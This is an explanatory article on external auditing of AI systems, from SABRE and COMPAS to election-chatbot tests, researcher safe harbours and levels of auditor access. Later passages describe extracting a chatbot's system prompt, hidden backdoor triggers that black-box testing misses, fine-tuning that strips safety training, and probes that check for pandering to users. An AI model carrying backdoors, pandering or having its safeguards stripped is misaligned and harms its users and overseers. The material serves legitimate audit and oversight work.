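# External audits of AI systems: third-party auditors, shared infrastructure and government audit powers

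## What is an external audit of an AI system?

An external audit of an AI system is an examination of the system, or of the company behind it, by people outside that company. The auditors compare what they find with stated criteria and report a judgement. The system might be software that ranks job applicants, a social network's feed, a chatbot, or a large general-purpose model that other companies build products on. The auditors might come from an accounting firm, a university laboratory, a newspaper, a campaign group or a government agency. Some work under contract with the company and read its internal records, while others can see only what any customer could.

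Most checking of AI still happens inside the companies that make or use it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of AI rules, catalogued 136 provisions. Ninety provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, and some count in both groups because they offer a choice. The usual argument for outside auditors is that companies have reasons to go easy on themselves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more information does not fully solve this, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

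"Audit" has no settled meaning. The speaker in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk at an AI event, thought the audience had already heard two or three definitions that day, including one about verifying properties of models on the chip and another about checking corporate practices. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini argue in *Who Audits the Auditors?* that, as a result, outsiders can hardly verify what a company means when it announces that its product has passed an audit.

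### Where the idea comes from

In 1960 American Airlines launched SABRE, a seat-booking computer system it had developed with IBM. By the mid-1970s travel agents across the United States could use it to book flights on most airlines. American's staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, even when it was not the best one. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) recounts how the company exploited this habit by choosing sorting rules that happened to reward the features of its own flights, a strategy employees nicknamed "screen science". The bias became less subtle over time, and agents and rival airlines began to see American flights at the top of the list that were much longer and more expensive than the alternatives.

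The rivals compiled data on these patterns. Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa, describes this exercise as one of the earliest known AI audits. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, opened an investigation in 1983. American's president, Robert Crandall, testified that favouring American's flights was the "competitive raison d'etre" of the system. In 1984 the Board required operators of reservation systems to tell anyone who asked which criteria the systems used to order flights and how much weight each carried, and it eventually banned what it called "display bias".

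Sandvig and colleagues told this story to propose that researchers carry out "algorithm audits" of internet platforms. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, credit them with the first formal proposal of the term. Sandvig and colleagues took the word "audit" mainly from social science. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed "audit studies" to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common job-market version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under names that suggest different races and compare the responses.

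Applying this method to platforms changed its purpose somewhat. The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords, and no particular landlord mattered much. But when one search engine has nearly the whole market, an audit of search engines is effectively an audit of Google, which can fight back. The 2014 paper sketched five designs: reading disclosed code, surveying users, sending automated queries, running fake accounts, and recruiting human testers. Sandvig and colleagues expected little from reading code alone, since an algorithm's behaviour also depends on its input data.

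The other ancestor of AI auditing is financial auditing, in which a company must open its books. Metaxa, by contrast, describes AI audits as systematic probing without direct access to a system's internals and typically without the company's consent. Scholars who start from the accounting tradition find this definition too loose. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) credit journalists, academics and non-profits with exposing serious faults in AI systems, but observe that such work is not conventionally counted as auditing. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adopts that convention and requires auditors to have formal access.

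The narrow usage would exclude the rival airlines' work on SABRE and most of what researchers have since done under the name Sandvig and colleagues gave it. It seems better to use the word broadly and state separately how much the auditor could see.

Sandvig also convened the eleven people who wrote *Auditing AI*, a short introduction that MIT Press published in 2026 and that is free to read online. The group, which includes Metaxa, calls itself the Marquand House Collective. Its members' expertise ranges from computer science and law to journalism, according to *Auditing AI Book Released*, an announcement by the ESC Center, which commissioned the book. Matias (2026), another member, writes in *Book: Auditing AI* that it is for anyone who wonders whether a piece of software is doing what they expect without causing trouble. More than half of the book covers what comes after testing: how to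 interpret results, what to do about them, and which institutions would make audits work.

### Audits and their neighbours

An evaluation is a test that measures what a system does, such as putting a thousand questions to a chatbot and finding that it answers 78 per cent correctly. An auditor can use that result as evidence by comparing it with a standard, such as a legal requirement or the claims in the company's own advertising, and reporting whether the system meets it. Brundage and colleagues also distinguish verification, which means confirming one specific claim, such as the amount of computing power a developer used in training. An audit in their sense can draw on both evaluation and verification, and it can cover a company's records and activities as well as its software. Everyday usage is less precise. For example, Matias, writing about the book, uses "audit" and "evaluation" almost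 interchangeably.

Certification is a formal statement that a system or an organisation meets a standard. In European law, the check that comes before this statement is often called a "conformity assessment". *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) notes that these assessments can be internal or external, and treats those that the EU's AI Act requires for "high-risk" systems before sale as largely self-assessment. A certificate may therefore rest on an external audit or on the company's own assessment. Accreditation concerns whether the assessor is competent.

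According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, an external audit needs a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail, that other people can act on. An impact assessment is broader and looser. It examines what a system may do to the people it affects and what trade-offs its makers have accepted, and it need not end in a verdict. Raji and colleagues add that the organisation under assessment usually carries it out itself, even when it consults outsiders.

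The literature also uses the term "assurance". In accounting, it means the confidence that an auditor's work gives to others, and Brundage and colleagues use it in much the same way. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses it instead of "audit" to name the whole activity, on the grounds that "audit" sounds punitive and backward-looking.

### The steps of an audit

Audits vary greatly in scale but follow much the same steps. An audit by Metaxa's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, presented in 2026, is small enough to illustrate them.

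The group chose to audit chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, on one subject, US abortion law, where a wrong answer can do serious harm. Other auditors choose different targets. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides audits of advanced AI into those of governance, of security and of the model itself. The choice of target limits what an auditor can conclude. Brundage and colleagues warn against testing one component in isolation and then judging the risks of the whole company.

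**Setting criteria.** The Pennsylvania group could take its right answers from the law, so it compiled every state's rules, down to the gestational week and the exceptions for sexual assault. Auditors rarely have right answers so readily available. *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides on the California Assembly's website, divides setting criteria into identifying harms (to which groups, and in what respect), defining metrics, and setting targets, which may be absolute or relative and may change over time.

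Much of the argument in an audit happens at this point. HASTAC's *Auditing AI* (2026), a review of the MIT Press book, summarizes the book's account of LYFT (Life Years from Transplant), a system for deciding who should have priority for a kidney. Auditors measured disparities by age, gender, geography and race, but they also challenged the choice of predictors, which shifted the debate to who should get the chance to live longer. An auditor who takes the system's objective as given can miss that debate. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audits Need a Power Test Not Just a Fairness Score* makes the same point with a health-care system designed to predict patients' spending. Such a system might predict spending accurately for every group and still be the wrong way to decide who needs care.

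*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the research on audits of whole AI systems, found that fewer than 5 per cent of the works refer to an established standard or certification, and that most of the audits lack an external, independent auditor. But more than 66 per cent of the works are concepts or proposals, so these figures describe a young research literature more than commercial practice.

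To gather evidence, the Pennsylvania researchers collected thousands of chatbot responses to questions that real people might ask. An auditor with more access could also have read internal documents, interviewed staff or examined the model.

Accuracy averaged about 78 per cent across the fifty states, ranging from 44 per cent in North Dakota to 99 per cent in Vermont, and was generally lower where the law was more restrictive. An auditor who reported only the average would have missed this variation, which was the main finding. The group also estimated, using assumptions Metaxa considers very conservative, that more than 1.3 million people could be getting wrong information at any given time. Because this estimate draws on national pregnancy data, it is better evidence of how many people are at risk of getting a wrong answer than of how many have received one.

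**Reporting.** Brundage and colleagues want an audit report to state its scope, its conclusions, the reasoning behind them and how much confidence they deserve. They would let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. They also want every report to list the conditions under which it remains valid, because companies keep changing their models and the surrounding software, and a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

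A company can ignore an audit. Ojewale and colleagues, who interviewed 35 people who do this work, argue that evaluation alone does not hold anyone to account, and that auditors also need ways to communicate results and press for changes. The Civil Aeronautics Board applied that pressure in the case of SABRE, the airline reservation system. The researchers in Pennsylvania have no comparable power over chatbot makers.

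One organisation need not carry out every part of an audit. Stein and colleagues divide the process into developing the audit, collecting evidence and judging that evidence, and they show that industries assign these steps differently. In US aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies assess the auditors.

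### First, second and third parties

Raji and colleagues describe an old convention of classifying audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, a customer or other contractual partner examines them or hires someone to do so, as when a city tests facial recognition software before buying it. In a third-party audit, the examiner is an ostensibly independent body whose specific task is the audit.

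Researchers disagree about whether an auditor hired by the audited company counts as a third party. In 2018 Facebook hired a non-profit organisation, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess the human-rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. Raji and colleagues give this as an example of a third-party audit. Hartmann and colleagues reserve that label for auditors with no contractual relationship to the developer, such as researchers, journalists, regulators and affected communities. They class contractors, including the big accounting firms, as second parties, which would make Facebook's assessment a second-party audit. Neither definition is wrong, and Raji and colleagues themselves warn that some readers may consider a consultant paid by the company "third party" but not "external".

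People who write policy mostly use the looser sense. Brundage and colleagues call for "third-party" auditing of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They have in mind private auditors whom those companies may well pay, and they list this arrangement as a risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), which analyses a state bill as it stood in the summer of 2026, gives the bill's definition of an "AI auditor" as a person or organisation that conducts an audit "on behalf of a third party". The third party there is the auditor's client, and the definition does not prevent that client from being the company under audit.

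The same analysis quotes a proposal by the AI company Anthropic under which developers would have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Independence would mean having no financial interest in the developer and no major conflicts of interest. The quoted wording does not specify whether a fee from the developer counts as a financial interest.

So the label "third-party" carries very little information by itself. It is more useful to know who chose the auditor and who paid.

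### Four questions to put to any audit

Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes and found that they differ in five ways: how the target and scope are chosen, how independent the auditor is, what privileges the auditor has, what professional standards apply, and what happens after the audit. Four questions are usually enough to tell one arrangement from another.

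*Who chooses the auditor?* A company that can choose can also look for a lenient one.

Who pays for an audit is a separate question from who chooses the auditor, since a public body can choose the auditor and bill the company. An auditor paid by the company it audits has a conflict of interest, though rules can limit its effects.

Audits differ in how much of the system the auditor can see. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and observe outputs, while one with white-box access can also inspect the model's internal workings. Every audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed in other industries gives auditors some way to get confidential information, but outsiders who examine AI products have struggled to get any.

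*Who must act on the result?* Sometimes a regulator can order changes. Often nobody has to do anything.

Four arrangements cover most of what happens in practice, and they answer these questions differently.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | What may the auditor see? | Who must act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company-commissioned audit** | The audited company | The audited company | Whatever the contract allows | The company, if a law or contract obliges it; otherwise nobody |
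| **Independent outside audit**, by researchers, journalists or campaigners with no contract with the company | The auditors choose themselves | Universities, foundations, newsrooms, campaign groups | Usually only what a user can see | Nobody; the auditors rely on publicity, regulators and courts |
| **Audit by a government-appointed auditor**, a private firm or non-profit | Usually a public body | The public body, or the company through a fee | Whatever the public body can secure for the auditor | Depends on the law behind the appointment |
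| **Government-run audit** | A public body uses its own staff | Taxpayers, sometimes with industry fees | Whatever the body's legal powers can compel | The company, where the body can enforce its findings |

The table shows typical cases, and a single dispute can fit more than one of them as it develops. The airlines that documented SABRE's bias worked from outside American Airlines and could not compel it to do anything. Their complaints led to a federal investigation by the Civil Aeronautics Board, which could write rules, and American then had to disclose how it sorted the flights.

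## How can outsiders test a deployed system without the company's help?

Outside auditors of hiring tools, feeds and chatbots either send a system inputs that they control or collect what it has already shown real people, then infer how it works from the outputs. Airlines had earlier worked in much the same way, using what travel agents saw on their screens to catch American Airlines favouring its own flights.

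### Five methods

Paired tests apply the résumé experiments of social science to software. The auditor sends a hiring tool many pairs of résumés that differ in one attribute, such as the name, and compares the average scores. Since nothing else differs, a consistent gap must come from that attribute. No other outside method gives such clean evidence of cause. But the applicants are fictional, so the test can't measure how many real people lost an interview. A test that varies only the name will also miss discrimination through other features. For example, a tool that ignores names may still disadvantage women by marking down career breaks. Auditors can also run paired tests on chatbots. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) describes how to compare a chatbot's answers to the same question asked in different dialects.

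A social media feed responds to weeks of behaviour, so comparing two inputs reveals little. Auditors create simulated accounts, give each a script (watch these videos, skip those) and record what the feed serves next. In 2021, The Wall Street Journal ran more than a hundred automated TikTok accounts with assigned interests and found that the app could infer those interests just from how long an account lingered on a video. Such experiments show how a feed reacts to a given pattern of behaviour, but they are weak evidence of what real users see, because scripts imitate people crudely and platforms try to detect fake accounts.

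Outsiders can scrape pages, which means collecting them automatically and in bulk. For *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), researchers sent Google 24,000 queries covering 243 countries and gathered 2.8 million results. They sent identical queries in 2024 and 2025, so any growth in AI-written answers had to come from changes on Google's side rather than in what people typed. But this method doesn't measure what people actually typed, or what Google showed to someone with a long search history.

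Other auditors ask users to donate their data, usually by installing a browser extension that copies what appears on their screens. New York University's Ad Observatory collected political advertisements from Facebook users this way. Donated data show what real users saw, which scripts and scrapers can only approximate. But volunteers are rarely typical of all users, and an auditor who only observes will struggle to identify what caused a pattern.

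All four methods can describe a system's behaviour without establishing whether any particular answer was right. An auditor who wants to check correctness needs a labelled test set, a list of questions or images with known correct answers, like the state-by-state abortion rules that the Pennsylvania researchers compiled. Testing the system on this list gives an error rate, which is easy to understand and compare. The rate applies only to the cases on the list, and a developer who obtains the list can improve the score without making the system much better on other cases.

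### COMPAS and the choice of measure

One of the founding studies of the field used public records. COMPAS is a risk score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, did not publish the formula. In 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica used Florida's strong open-records law to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed with COMPAS in Broward County over two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, matched them by name and date of birth to about 80,000 criminal records, and checked who was arrested again within two years. The matching had an error rate of 3.75 per cent in a random sample of 400 cases.

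The main comparison covered 7,214 defendants with enough follow-up. ProPublica counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. The first row below is calculated from its published counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low score | 28% | 48% |
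| Of those with a medium or high score, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the middle two rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high risk score. Northpointe replied by citing the last row. It argued that a medium or high score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, and that ProPublica's error rates differed because the groups reoffended at different rates.

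Both sides had the arithmetic right. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) and Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) then proved that, special cases such as perfect prediction aside, no score can satisfy both standards when base rates differ. Chouldechova's version fits on one line:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's reoffending rate, PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders the score misses. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their false-positive rates must differ.

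A score can wrongly flag a larger share of the people who would not reoffend in one group than in another, even if nobody treats the groups differently. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have reoffending rates of 50 and 40 per cent. In each group, the score catches 60 per cent of the reoffenders, and 60 per cent of the people it flags are reoffenders. In the first group, it correctly flags 300 people and wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who would not have reoffended, or 40 per cent. In the second, it correctly flags 240 and wrongly flags 160 of the 600 who would not have reoffended, or 27 per cent.

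The gap may still be harmful. A judge who wants to know what a high score means will care about the last row of the table, while a defendant who would not have reoffended will care about the second. An auditor has to choose a measure and defend the choice, and collecting more data won't settle which one is right. Neither measure corrects for possible bias in the arrest data. ProPublica measured reoffending by arrests that led to a jail booking, so if police arrest Black offenders more readily than white ones, the recorded outcomes are already biased.

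Because ProPublica published its data, others could find mistakes in its analysis. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. This inflated the overall reoffending rate from about 36 to 45 per cent but barely changed the false-positive and false-negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held. ProPublica also claimed that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score even after adjusting for age, prior crimes and other factors. That claim is less reliable, because the adjustment depends on guessing how a secret formula uses age.

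### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had no records to request, so they built a test set for *Gender Shades* (2018). They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each face by gender and skin type. They then ran the photographs through commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, which classified each face as male or female.

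The three systems were between 88 and 94 per cent accurate overall, but their error rates differed widely by group. They misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, the error rates were 20.8 per cent for Microsoft, 34.5 per cent for Face++ and 34.7 per cent for IBM.

In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for the paper *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 per cent at Microsoft, 4.1 per cent at Face++ and 17 per cent at IBM. They also tested two companies that the first study had not named. Error rates for the same group were 31.4 per cent at Amazon and 22.5 per cent at Kairos, a smaller firm.

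The comparison suggests, but does not prove, that being named pushed the first three companies to act. Nobody assigned companies to the two groups at random, and Microsoft or IBM might have improved anyway. A better score on 1,270 portraits of politicians also does not show that the software works equally well on blurred security camera images, or that anyone should use it on them.

Gender Shades also influenced government testing. According to Raji and colleagues, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had tested facial recognition products for years but began measuring differences between demographic groups only after the study. NIST found that some products misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

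### How many cases are enough?

With gaps of 20 or 30 points, the roughly 270 darker-skinned women in the test set were plenty. Most disparities are smaller, and an auditor should work out the necessary sample before collecting anything. Two conventions set the standard. A significance level of 5 per cent means that, if the groups do not really differ, the auditor will wrongly announce a difference one time in twenty. Power of 80 per cent means that, if the expected difference is real, the auditor will detect it four times in five. For two independent groups of equal size, the number of cases needed in each is approximately:

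n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power; p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Suppose a hiring tool selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women. The first term is 7.84, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49, and the squared gap is 0.01, which gives about 385 people per group. If the tool instead selects 45 per cent of women, the bracket barely changes but the squared gap falls to 0.0025, so the auditor needs about 1,560 people per group, roughly four times as many.

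Small samples also produce false alarms. American employment regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, which treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign when it falls below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. If a tool gives everyone exactly a 50 per cent chance of selection, and an audit tests 20 applicants from each of two groups, one group will fall below the four-fifths line about 46 per cent of the time by luck alone. The problem gets worse when auditors look at combinations such as older Asian women, because each combination contains fewer people. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes replacing fixed thresholds with tests that adapt to the size of the group, and calculating the smallest gap that the data could reveal for each group. An audit that finds no disparity is only weak evidence against gaps smaller than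 that.

Asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly does not solve this problem. Running 100 questions five times measures how consistent the chatbot is, but it does not produce 500 independent cases, because a chatbot that fails a question once will probably fail it again.

### Testing chatbots on the 2026 elections

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a non-profit called Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to test seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. Gardner (2026) reports the interim results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The researchers took questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races by late October.

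In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9 per cent could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions contained false or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In Spanish, 32 per cent of voting answers were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14 per cent for the same questions in English.

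Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected to the method. NPR reported in November, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, that part of the test had used Anthropic's developer interface, through which programmers connect software to a model. The company said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there. The non-profit replied that it had got comparable results through the web product. Microsoft instead told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers.

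Auditors have known for some time that developer interfaces do not always give the same answers as the chatbots. *AI doesn't have all the answers* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) describes a test in which a panel of experts that included election officials rated half of the models' answers to voters' questions as inaccurate. The test used developer interfaces, and the article warned that the chatbots' answers might differ. Researchers keep using these interfaces because they are cheap and easy to automate.

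The best measurement of the difference between developer and chatbot interfaces comes from Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both interfaces within seconds of each other, using fresh browser sessions with memory switched off. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the developer interface. But on a test of whether the model sides with whoever is telling the story, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28 points better through the developer interface. On a test of social bias, the ranking of GPT 5.4 Thinking and GPT 5.3 Instant reversed between the two interfaces.

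This evidence partly supports Anthropic's objection, because the channel matters enough that results from one cannot be assumed to hold for the other. But the models tended to do better through the developer interface, which is the opposite of what would help the company's case. The evidence does not settle the matter, because Wang and colleagues turned web search off where they could, and none of their nine tests concerned elections, where a company may have added special safeguards to its public product. Publishing the answers from both channels side by side would do much to resolve it.

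In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) ran a second election test for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. They put questions about ten states to six models and reported the results in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*. They compiled full answers from official sources in advance. An AI model flagged possible errors, and seven analysts made the final judgement on the answers to ordinary voter questions. In English, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered accurately and completely 89 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6.

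The resemblance is loose because De la Fuente and colleagues also counted a correct answer as a failure if it left out something a voter would need. Across all six models, 29 per cent of English answers failed, but only 12 per cent were outdated or wrong. They too tested Claude through a developer interface, as they did every other model except Meta's, so their result cannot be used to answer Anthropic's objection.

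Each model was asked 150 of these voter questions in English, once each. By the formula above, that is more than the 40 or so needed to tell a score of 89 per cent from one of 64. But the ranking of the top two models, GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash (84 per cent), means little, because separating them would take about 730 questions each, or somewhat fewer if the analysis takes into account that both got the same questions.

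Testing the public product is slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours to avoid burdening the companies or setting off their bot detectors. At that pace, the 3,120 queries needed to distinguish 50 per cent from 45 per cent would take more than 60 hours. The product may also change during that time. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues point out in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) that companies make many updates silently, even when the model's name stays the same.

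Harvey and colleagues suggest that auditors who cannot automate their queries and lack the resources to type them by hand could test a copy of the chatbot instead. The auditor extracts the chatbot's hidden instructions, known as its system prompt, and gives them to the publicly available model underneath. They consider Khanmigo, a tutoring chatbot, a good candidate because its underlying model is publicly known. However, the copy may not match the chatbot well. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated system prompts to models accessed through the developer interface, the models became about as inconsistent as the chatbots, but the average absolute gap in accuracy between the two fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Outsiders cannot see the other layers that shape an answer, and better tools will not remove this limit of black-box access.

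### The legal risks

Auditors who create fake accounts, scrape pages or automate a browser often break the platform's terms of service. For years American researchers feared that this was also a crime. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, it is illegal to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and some prosecutors treated breaking the terms of service as a violation of the act.

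Christian Sandvig, who led the 2014 paper on algorithm audits, and other researchers challenged this reading in court because they wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination with fictitious jobseekers. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) a federal district court held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the Act. The planned research was therefore not a crime, so the court dismissed the case. The Supreme Court narrowed the law nationwide in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a police sergeant who had taken money to search a licence-plate database. It ruled that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they were entitled to obtain. The Court left open whether a contract alone, without a technical barrier such as a password, can put something off limits.

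These rulings make prosecution of an ordinary audit much less likely, but a company can still sue for breach of contract or close the auditor's account. Closing an account is quicker than suing and doesn't require a judge. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of the researchers behind NYU's Ad Observatory and cut off their access to its data, citing users' privacy and its obligations under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. An official at the Commission publicly replied that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

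Chatbot makers have even more control than Facebook did, because their most capable products generally require an account and nobody else can see the answers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, an image generator, gave no warning or explanation when it repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that it reproduced copyrighted images. The artist quickly lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees, and the company made it hard to start again by banning credit cards and email addresses.

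The same paper includes accounts from researchers who chose safer topics, or shared their findings only with close contacts, because they did not know what a company would tolerate. These accounts come from people who did the research anyway, so they leave out anyone who decided against it because of the uncertainty.

Outside testers also face a risk under copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts getting around technical locks on protected works, and a company might argue that its model's safeguards count as such locks. Researchers asked for an exemption for studying generative AI, but the Librarian of Congress, who decides on these exemptions, refused it in October 2024.

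### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise that people who follow agreed rules will not be punished for their research. Security researchers already have some safe harbours. Many companies invite them to look for flaws, and the US Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Most of these promises cover research into break-ins and leaks, but not prompting a chatbot for hate speech to see whether it will comply.

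Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two commitments, one legal and one technical. Under the legal commitment, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules, which typically require researchers to report a flaw promptly and keep the details confidential, usually for 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic had reserved for themselves. Under the technical commitment, it would make reasonable efforts not to suspend researchers' accounts and would reinstate any it suspended by mistake. Universities or other trusted bodies could decide who counts as a researcher, so that access would not depend on friendly relations with the company.

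People with bad intentions may call themselves researchers. The legal promise can deal with this because protection depends on what a person did, which a court can examine afterwards, so someone who misused the output would lose that protection. The technical promise is harder to keep because a company has to decide at once whether a stream of alarming prompts comes from a researcher or a criminal. Neither promise can override criminal law, which in some places makes it illegal to generate certain images for any purpose.

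More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour in March 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research* reports that none of the seven developers whose policies Longpre and colleagues had examined offered comprehensive protection at that time. OpenAI had extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, but its exact scope remained unclear.

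In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that connects businesses with outside security testers, published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that any organisation can adopt. Adopters recognise good-faith AI testing as authorised and, CyberScoop reports, promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if third parties pursue claims. They can display a banner on their HackerOne profile. Companies do not have to write their own text, and researchers know what protection they have before they begin. However, companies with the most to hide have the least reason to adopt the text, and it does not protect auditors who test a company that has not adopted it.

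A statute could bind those companies too. Brundage and colleagues want one that protects researchers from both lawsuits and account suspensions, but only if they can show they acted responsibly. Some laws instead require platforms to give certain researchers data. In the United States, though, outside testers of chatbots in 2026 still rely mainly on the companies' own promises for protection.

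## How much access, data and computing power does an auditor need?

Outsiders who test a chatbot without its maker's help see its answers and little else. Companies can show auditors far more, but are reluctant to because they want to protect trade secrets and private data. Researchers know much less about how far each extra piece of access improves an audit, or whether running more tests would improve it just as much.

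### The ladder of access

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of calculation and produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A company can give an auditor access at several points in this process.

The lowest level of access is to the model's answers, though even at this level companies can give auditors more or less. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists extras such as the model's written reasoning, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and the option to switch off the filters around the model. These extras help an auditor tell whether a model is unable to do something dangerous or only refuses to.

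An auditor who can read a model's output probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular answer directly. Without them, an auditor has to collect answers, and would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one particular dangerous answer that the model gives once in 10,000 attempts.

At a higher level of access, auditors can see activations, the numbers that each layer produces while the model is working, and can train a small program, called a probe, to find patterns in them. The highest level adds the weights, the billions of numbers that the model learned in training. With the weights, auditors can calculate gradients, which show how to change an input to push the model towards a chosen output, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. Black-box access is limited to the lowest level, white-box access extends to the weights, and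 anything in between is usually called grey-box access.

Training data, source code, internal test results and interviews with staff are separate from this ladder, since an auditor can read a company's files without access to its model. For some purposes they are the best evidence. For example, an auditor cannot tell from the weights whether managers ignored a warning before a release. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs, and to interview staff about matters the files don't cover.

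Auditors also need time and money. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a week or less. Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 if it lasts from several weeks to a few months and relies heavily on the company's own statements, and that it might cost $1 million or more if the auditors spend months gathering most of the evidence themselves.

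### The case against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for deeper access. A language model accepts so many possible inputs that an auditor can try only a tiny share of them and has to guess which ones matter. Ordinary test questions are unlikely to find a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that someone has built in to make the model misbehave. Queries can prove that a model has a fault but not that it has none, however many the auditor runs. An auditor who sees only the final answer also can't tell whether the model behaved safely or a filter caught its mistake.

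White-box access can help auditors get around these problems. Gradients let an auditor search systematically for harmful inputs. Fine-tuning can expose abilities that safety training suppressed but did not remove, because a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of that training. A model's internals can also provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to users' politics. If no probe can predict from the chatbot's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence against pandering than any number of balanced-looking answers.

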